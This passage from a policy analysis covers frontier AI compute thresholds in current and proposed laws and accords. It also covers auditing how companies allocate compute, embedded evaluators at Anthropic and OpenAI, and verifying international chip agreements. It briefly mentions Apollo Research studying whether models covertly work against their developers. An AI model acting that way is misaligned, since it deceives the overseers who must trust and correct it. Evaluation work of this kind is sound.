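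Repeated updates could bring some of these models back into scope. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and updates it three times, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ each time, the third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. The developer could restart the count by pretraining a new model. A regulator would need the developer's records to know whether a release was an update or a new model.

A law's scope can have a large effect on the coverage formula. Suppose a developer has 60 units of compute, half for serving customers and half for research. Its one model above the threshold uses 12 units to serve customers and took 2 units to train. A news report would say the company is "covered" whether the law's duties apply only to that model or to everything the company does. But in the first case 14 of the 60 units are in scope and c is about 0.23, while in the second c is 1.

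The EU's main duties also apply to models, but its lower threshold makes this less of a problem. For now, EU law covers some American models that the law in their developers' home state does not. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sold in both California and Europe falls under the EU's duties for systemic risk but not under SB 53.

Lawmakers could fix this without lowering the compute threshold. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes a version of the bill that would also have covered models expected to match what 10²⁶ operations could achieve in 2024. This effective-compute test keeps up with better methods, but developers have to predict a model's performance before training and have an obvious reason to predict low.

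A law could also select developers by their spending. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes transparency duties for companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. An auditor can check spending against a company's accounts, and the company can't reduce it by splitting up a training run. But a frugal developer could build a dangerous model and remain exempt, while a company that spent heavily on harmless products would be covered. If the aim is to keep covering the frontier companies as their methods change, spending still looks like the better test.

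Any fixed threshold will need revision. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, recommend that a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify who is covered. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

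### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to shut down powerful AI systems and would let the government order them to do so. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute at U.S. cloud prices. The bill would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from it. It would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

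The amount of compute covered by a dollar threshold depends on the price of computing. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 25% utilisation, that is about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half of California's threshold. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy about 8.9 × 10²⁵. Cheaper computing would therefore exempt larger models, while better training methods would make each operation more productive. However, the bill refers to compute used to "develop" a system, which could include experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to settle such questions.

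The bill is aimed at whoever operates a model, so a developer that only publishes weights for others to download does not seem to meet the definition, but a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting those weights would. An American host could therefore have duties for a Chinese model whose developer had none, although the host could switch off only its own copies. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights, so this gap might not last.

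The bill also excludes models that a company keeps for internal use. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the July break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the proposal, involved one model still in internal testing. The break-in also happened during an evaluation, and the bill's emergency powers generally exclude structured tests, so the bill might not have applied to it.

### Voluntary commitments

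The White House's framework for testing frontier models before release supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Participation is voluntary, and the framework reportedly applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. On 9 September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the framework. Until the government does, outsiders cannot tell exactly which developers and models it covers. If the report about closed models is right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

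The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has a public text and was signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and give a board committee oversight. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so the accord applies at an earlier stage than many rules on model release. It creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

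A regime that names its members can avoid the problem of models just under a threshold. Anthropic signed the "super intelligence" accord as a company, so it would struggle to argue that its best model is not a frontier model because training took only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. But the accord reaches only those who sign. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nvidia's signature is also a reason not to simply add up the chips associated with signatories, since Nvidia designs most of the relevant hardware but its customers decide how to use what they buy.

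Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both documents, so adding together the compute of each document's signatories would count theirs twice.

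### Amodei's outline and the MIRI draft

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants legislation that applies earlier in a model's life. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess risks under his outline before training a model or using it internally. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

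The waiting period would apply even to models that are never released to customers. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents involving such models, and large developers to provide risk frameworks and confidential summaries as well, but it imposes no waiting period. The Kill Switch bill does not cover them. For anyone worried about automated AI research, the stage before release matters more than release itself. Which companies would have to wait depends on the definitions in an eventual bill. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, so SB 53 and RAISE could remain in force alongside it. For China, he proposes international coordination and export controls.

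The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the widest scope. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. It would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would seek worldwide participation and put pressure on states that stayed out.

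The chip limit supports the training limits. At 25% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10²² operations and about eight years to perform 10²⁴. At 50% utilisation in the faster 8-bit format, those times fall to about a week and about two years. The owner of one small cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without inspectors noticing, but a prohibited run would take years. Someone with many hidden clusters could go faster if the software could coordinate them. Scher and colleagues also want restrictions on research, because better algorithms would let developers do more below any limit.

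### Who is in scope

The table shows what each regime covers on paper. For the EU AI Act, it shows only the duties for models with systemic risk. "Small labs" means companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Regime | Leading US labs | Chinese labs | Open-weight developers | Small labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP or if designated | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP or if designated |
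| EU Code of Practice | Most; Meta declined | No leading lab on the first list | Only signatories | Only signatories |
| California SB 53 | Yes, mainly for models above 10²⁶ | In principle, above 10²⁶ | Yes, above 10²⁶ | Lighter duties, above 10²⁶ |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, mainly for models above 10²⁶ | In principle, with a link to New York | Yes, above 10²⁶ | Lighter duties, above 10²⁶ |
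| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes, with enough revenue from the system | Only with a hosted service and enough revenue | Not for publishing weights alone | No |
| White House testing framework | Volunteers | No known participant | Reportedly not | Unclear |
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | No | Only signatories | No |
| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta | Chinese government did not sign | Only signatories | Only signatories |
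| Amodei's outline | Yes | Through separate measures | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |
| MIRI draft treaty | Yes | Yes, if China joins | Yes | Yes, above 10²² FLOP or 16 H100-equivalents |

The leading American labs appear in every row of the table, but the binding rules that already apply to them mostly require transparency and risk management. None of the listed laws in force caps the size of a training run. Chinese labs come into scope mainly through foreign sales, so EU and American state laws don't cover a model that a company uses only in China.

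### Low thresholds or high ones

Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model needs, and they consider it worse to set a threshold too high than too low. A low threshold also takes longer to become outdated as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, just above the EU's threshold.

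A low threshold also covers many organisations that are nowhere near the frontier. A university department or a hospital could own more than 16 H100s, and the MIRI draft would require it to move them to a monitored facility. The draft acknowledges that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although they recognised that those companies' models might become dangerous later. Even a high threshold doesn't settle the complaint. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the $500 million revenue tests spare them much work.

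A low threshold can also strain verification. Suppose 40 large data centres hold 85 of the world's 100 units of compute, 1,000 small sites hold another 10, and inspectors can check 50 sites thoroughly. If a high threshold covers only the large sites, inspectors can check them all and confirm 85 units. Lowering the threshold to include the small sites raises coverage to 95 units, but the ten remaining inspections would verify only about 0.1 unit more. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would confirm only about 5 units. A low threshold therefore requires either many more inspectors or a firm policy of visiting the biggest sites first.

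The small sites may still matter more than their share of chips suggests. Many of their owners will obey a rule without an inspection, and inspectors can use mandatory registrations to decide where to look. The harm from missing one developer also depends on the regime's purpose. If a transparency law misses a few developers, the public can still learn a great deal about the rest, but a single developer could make a ban on building superintelligence fail completely. The MIRI draft therefore needs low limits, while SB 53 does not.

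A regime short of a ban can set different thresholds for different duties. Registering a training run is a small burden, so the threshold for it could be 10²⁵ operations or lower. Embedded auditors and waiting periods are much more burdensome, and governments could reserve them for companies with very large research budgets or models near the top of a capability index. Once a company qualifies, the duties should apply to all its strongest models, including those it uses only internally and those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

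## Checking how a company uses its compute

Once a company's compute is in scope, its contribution to verified coverage depends on v, the fraction whose use an outsider can confirm. An auditor has to establish that the company uses the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it isn't also using compute the auditor can't see.

Suppose a company reports that it has 100,000 chips and uses 20% of them for capabilities research, and an auditor confirms this from complete records of those chips. If the company also rents 20,000 chips that the auditor doesn't know about and uses them all for research, the true share is 33%.

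Lifland (2026) builds a proposal on these two checks in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would verify the reports. He argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on these verified reports, even where the rule doesn't mention compute. For example, if a rule made a company wait before using a new model in its own research, an auditor would need to know that none of the company's internal workloads runs that model. This requires separating internal from external workloads and accounting for all the chips.

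Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs is not enough. Like Anthropic, he worries that companies would keep finding better methods during a delay and then make a sudden jump. He adds that rivals could steal the unused methods in the meantime. To slow the search for methods, a regime has to restrict research compute as a whole, which it can hardly do without auditing how companies allocate their compute. He describes his confidence as "medium". His argument applies only to rules that slow development, and not to rules like the duty to publish a risk framework in California's SB 53, which doesn't require counting chip-hours.

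### From workload logs to a published figure

A week after Lifland's post, Dean and Larsen set out how a company could produce such a disclosure. The company would first log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours, chip type and time. For customer use, the log would also give the account, model, amount of text processed and whether any of that text later feeds into training. For a research job, it would give the owner, code and datasets, with links to the other jobs and AI agents the job started. Those links would be essential at some companies. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

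The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. Suppose research takes 1 million hours on Nvidia's GB200 and serving customers takes 4 million hours on Amazon's Trainium2. Research is 20% of the raw hours, but 49% of the H100-hours at Epoch AI's ratios of about 2.5 H100s per GB200 and 0.66 per Trainium2. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

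Sorting workloads is harder. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities research if it helps make AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to support any of these. AI classifiers would do part of the sorting and people the rest.

The company would also estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips, chips that were down and new racks not yet in service. With that figure, an auditor can compare the logs with the hardware. A stock equal to 100,000 H100s provides 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the logs cover 93% of them, the company has to explain the other 2.35 million.

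Dean and Larsen give an example of a company that isn't pacing:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data feed back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% that feeds back into training also counts towards capabilities, bringing the total to 66%. In a second example, with pacing, capabilities research takes 20% of compute and serving customers takes 51%. The company would give up about 70% of its capabilities compute and use most of the freed compute to earn revenue.

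Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish its compute allocation every two weeks and that a third-party auditor verify the whole disclosure. The company would also include its method, an estimate of the error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. It would choose these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

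A sample of 30 can detect large mislabelling. Suppose a company labels 20% of its compute as non-capabilities research, but 6 percentage points of that are capabilities work. Each draw then has a 30% chance of landing on mislabelled work, so the chance that all 30 miss it is 0.7³⁰, or about 2 in 100,000. If only half a percentage point is mislabelled, the sample misses it about 47% of the time, though a series of disclosures would probably reveal it within a few months. These estimates hold only if a reviewer can recognise capabilities work from the description. Large errors are therefore more likely to go undetected where experts disagree about the label or where the work was never logged.

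An auditor needs outside records to find compute missing from a company's logs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs should match their cloud providers' invoices. At Google DeepMind, an auditor would have to rely more on Google's own purchase and data-centre records. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the compute that five large American developers use, including rented capacity. An auditor could use those estimates to find a large gap in a company's declared total, but they are too rough to detect a small one.

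### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen list seven places where this basic procedure could go wrong. They worry most about compute used outside the company's own systems and capabilities work put in the wrong category. Either can happen without anyone lying outright, so they want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither. They estimate that an error of about 6% would remain after further auditing. That figure depends on their own estimate of how well the extra measures would work, since it doesn't come from a trial at a real company, and it could be much too low.

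Suppose a regime limits capabilities research to 20% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 20% may be using 26%. That is 30% more than the limit, and in a year it would give the company as much research compute as a compliant rival of the same size would have in 15.6 months. If the error is instead 6% of the capabilities figure itself, the true share is at most 21.2%, which hardly matters. A regulator should plan for the larger error. To be sure that the true share was no more than 20%, it would have to set the limit on the reported share at 14%.

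Even at 26%, the limit would achieve most of its purpose. A company that started at 66%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would have cut its capabilities compute by 61% instead of 70%. The same six-point error matters far more when the limit is tight. In the AI Futures Project's example, 70% of compute goes to outside customers and 25% to open safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. The error would raise that to 11%, more than double.

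If the errors were independent from one fortnight to the next and typically about six points, the error in a year's average of 26 disclosures would be about 6/√26, or 1.2 points. But averaging doesn't remove the error if a company always puts the same kind of project in the wrong category. Auditors should therefore spend more effort on classification rules than on one-off mistakes.

### What Anthropic has published

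Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 are a partial disclosure of this kind. Infobae reported that safety work used 6% of all research compute but 12% of the part driven by AI agents. Anthropic considers both figures conservative and cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

These are shares of research compute, so they are larger than they would be as shares of total compute, which Dean and Larsen's table uses. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, training, research and internal use made up an estimated 66% or more of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety's share of the total was about 4%, the same as non-capabilities research in the table. The comparison is rough because the filing gives costs over six months and the breakdown covers one week.

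Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from a single week whether 6% is typical. According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the company's post, an outside check would need published definitions of the categories and a fresh run of the classifier on a random sample of the workloads. Neither seems especially difficult. Anthropic itself calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

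### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor who checks workloads has to work inside the company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier company to give a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He considers this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this access at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

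Six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Otherwise, employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

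Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and publish without approval, subject to redactions.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study of Anthropic's research speed, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Redactions might be less of a problem for an audit of compute, because a company can release a few percentages without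 the records behind them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. They can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The tasks are narrow:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
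- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks involves checking how OpenAI allocates its compute. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that they also don't include checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic at least plans to have its evaluators monitor compute allocation.

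The publication terms at OpenAI are tighter too. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

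Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those are fair points about a pilot, but open contact with staff is close to essential for a compute audit, because the engineers who run the clusters are the people most likely to know about a workload missing from the logs.

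### Grading the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence about a company's use of compute to the strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company's own records and labels | Anthropic's figures for July 2026 |
| Outside estimate | Chip sales, contracts and power use | Epoch AI's estimates of compute by developer |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal documents and staff, on agreed questions | METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI |
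| Audit of compute | Logs, random samples and a check for missing chips | Dean and Larsen's proposal |
| Audit with legal penalties | The same, with liability for false figures | Dean and Larsen's longer-term aim |

A self-report adds nothing to v. An outside estimate helps confirm how many chips a company has but gives little information about how it uses them. Embedded evaluators can raise v only if someone asks them to look at compute. So v for compute allocation is at or near zero at every frontier company today, including the two that have let evaluators in.

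Legal penalties give companies a stronger reason not to report false figures. Dean and Larsen propose that companies first put the disclosure in the risk framework that SB 53 already requires, and later move it to financial filings or a dedicated regulation with real liability. Executives could still lie, and employees could still hide things from them. But a chief executive who is liable for the number has a good reason to find out whether it is right, so the company would probably do much of the checking itself. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties are harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify an allocation, although it would still prefer auditors with extensive access.

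### Disputed labels, trade secrets and scarce auditors

The most common objection to allocation audits is that nobody can clearly separate safety research from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition. They propose counting all mixed work as capabilities, so that disputes affect only the small category of work a company wants to exempt. They think the definition is good enough if a company can't use exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

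The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum for safety research that wouldn't require auditors to distinguish it from capabilities research. A company could count compute towards the minimum only if it published the code and results. Anyone who used that compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best models and methods out of these experiments, which would make the safety research less useful. The project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, allowing auditors to approve exceptions, and raising it to 25% if the results are good. Requiring publication seems a better basis for a safety minimum than asking auditors to judge researchers' intentions, but it doesn't help with a cap on capabilities research, which would still need a definition of what counts.

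Companies also object that compute figures are trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and gives this as a reason for showing it to evaluators instead of the public. Fortnightly allocation figures could show a rival, for example, that a company had just moved a large share of its chips into research. Lifland would like public figures but thinks verification could work without them, as long as the auditors see everything. A company could also publish percentages and keep its total secret, but then outsiders couldn't compare the total with independent estimates, and would rely entirely on the auditor to confirm that no chips were left out of it.

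Companies that agree on a common cap also face an antitrust risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American law may treat the cap as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the law firm considers government involvement important and thinks new legislation may be necessary. A company that publishes its own allocation without any agreement with rivals should face much less of this risk.

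Customer privacy limits what an auditor can confirm. Some customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps no record of what they send or receive. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log for these customers would omit the transcript but still include the account, the model, the amount of text and the chip-hours. An auditor could use this to check the volume of work and who requested it, but it would be less reliable for checking the work's purpose. If such customers used 15% of a company's compute and an auditor could confirm none of it, v could not exceed 0.85. A regime could accept this if it treated the unconfirmed part as a known gap and watched for sudden growth in it.

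There are also very few auditors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. His objection is convincing for a general review of risk, where a small team would struggle even to read the documents. An audit of compute is narrower, and software can do much of the matching between logs, invoices and hardware, so six people might manage it at one company if they did little else.

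The worry about independence is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and METR works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could lower v at two of the largest developers at once. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI to buy it. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess, and it is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project proposes risk assessments for which governments would mandate a set of outside assessors with access to every frontier company. The same arrangement would suit compute audits, since a company could no longer choose a more lenient auditor, and each auditor could compare how different companies classify similar work.

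## Checking compute across rival states

An auditor at Anthropic or OpenAI can compare the company's logs with a cloud provider's invoices, and a court can punish the company for falsifying either. But a government that wants to break an agreement can make the two sets of records match. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for a state that gets its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI companies to deceive inspectors together. Such a state can also close a site to foreigners, refuse flights over it and threaten employees who talk.

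Even a government that obeys the rules has reasons to keep inspectors out. An article in War on the Rocks borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. An AI cluster is about as conspicuous as a silo but, like a fermenter, can do both permitted and prohibited work. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites work for its military. The inspector's government could also store harmless-looking data and analyse it years later with better AI.

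Talks on AI safety were among the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says any such talks are vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and intent.

Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

- The declared work took place as described.
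- That work followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large hidden clusters.

The first three claims determine v in the formula for verified coverage, and the fourth determines whether the denominator is right. A state that wants to cheat will falsify whichever claim inspectors are worst at checking, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is little use if the state can easily build a secret one.

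### Tracking chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. A registry would list each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This can confirm where chips are, but not what they compute.

The supply chain is narrow enough to make tracking plausible. Besides TSMC, which dominates chip manufacturing, it depends on three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could already keep new chips inside a monitored system, provided they halted production at any factory they couldn't track. But their analysis doesn't cover how the United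 States and China would check each other's enforcement. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, so a complete registry would need foreign monitors in Chinese factories as well as at TSMC.

Chips already in use are harder to register, but simple accounting can still expose a gap. In a case described by Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Investigators can't tell from this difference where the missing chips went, but it gives them a place to start. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American export controls include no means of checking who uses a chip, or for what, after its sale.

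### Looking for hidden data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods into three groups: those that need no consent from the country under suspicion, those that need its consent, and those that need rules about the hardware itself. Satellites are the most developed method in the first group.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant to remove the heat. Cooling towers would look odd on a building that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In a test they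 cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, also think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and could locate large ones within days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their own figure depends on a single open-source analysis and assumes nobody is hiding the site. If a state is hiding its clusters, they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

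Electricity records have similar limits. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of that size is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that a site contains AI chips. The test also becomes weaker as chips become more efficient. If chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could spread a cluster across ordinary data centres that already have enough power.

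Inspectors need little new technology to count the chips in any building they enter, but they have to know which buildings to visit. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several, and Baker and colleagues likewise treat images and inspections as supplements. A state could hide a data centre underground or underwater, but it would need specialist contractors, some of whom might reveal it.

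### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For a team of 30, it would be about 26%. A state can lower the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

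Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so a meeting alone would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications or recruit sources without the other state's cooperation. These methods can produce evidence about all four claims, and governments could start using them sooner than any new hardware.

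The reliability of intelligence is unknown because nobody can measure how often closed groups keep their secrets. Intelligence is also hard to share. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, but a third country may not believe an American accusation against China without seeing the source.

### Measuring what known chips do

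Chip security features could give the most direct evidence. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job, including the code and data it used. Confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already offer, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. But the state under inspection physically controls the chips and may also have authority over their makers.

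Separate devices can avoid part of this problem. A network tap records data passing between chips or in and out of a data centre, and inspectors compare the traffic with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device on the link between a data centre and the internet, where all outside traffic has to pass. A tap there misses work that stays inside the building. Engineers would have to redesign proprietary networking hardware to record every exchange between chips.

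Inspectors could also add power meters to existing data centres. In one experiment, a fast current probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Inspectors will rarely get that close, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter for the whole facility. Such a meter can detect synchronous training, in which many chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results in step. Disguising this pattern is expensive. However, other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the meter, because it detects the regular cycle rather than training itself.

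Energy use might also limit how much undeclared work a data centre could do, since every operation uses energy. If the declared jobs should have used 80% of the metered energy, the other 20% could be waste or secret computing, and an operator could deliberately write inefficient code to make waste the more believable explanation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) leaves open how tight this limit is.

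### Re-running work in a jointly trusted data centre

To check a training run directly, inspectors would need code, data and model weights that no state wants a rival to have. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, propose a way around this:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*. These are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
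2. Inspectors choose some of the work to examine.
3. The owner sends the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build and secure.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, check the work against the rules and release only the result.

According to Lawfare, under an agreement between the United States and China, each country could confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data.

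The second step can rely on a random sample of records, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes, to keep costs down. If 1% of a state's records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample misses unrecorded work, so inspectors also need taps or energy readings. A developer might also design code or data that passes a partial re-run even though the declared training never happened. Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

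### Where the studies disagree on readiness

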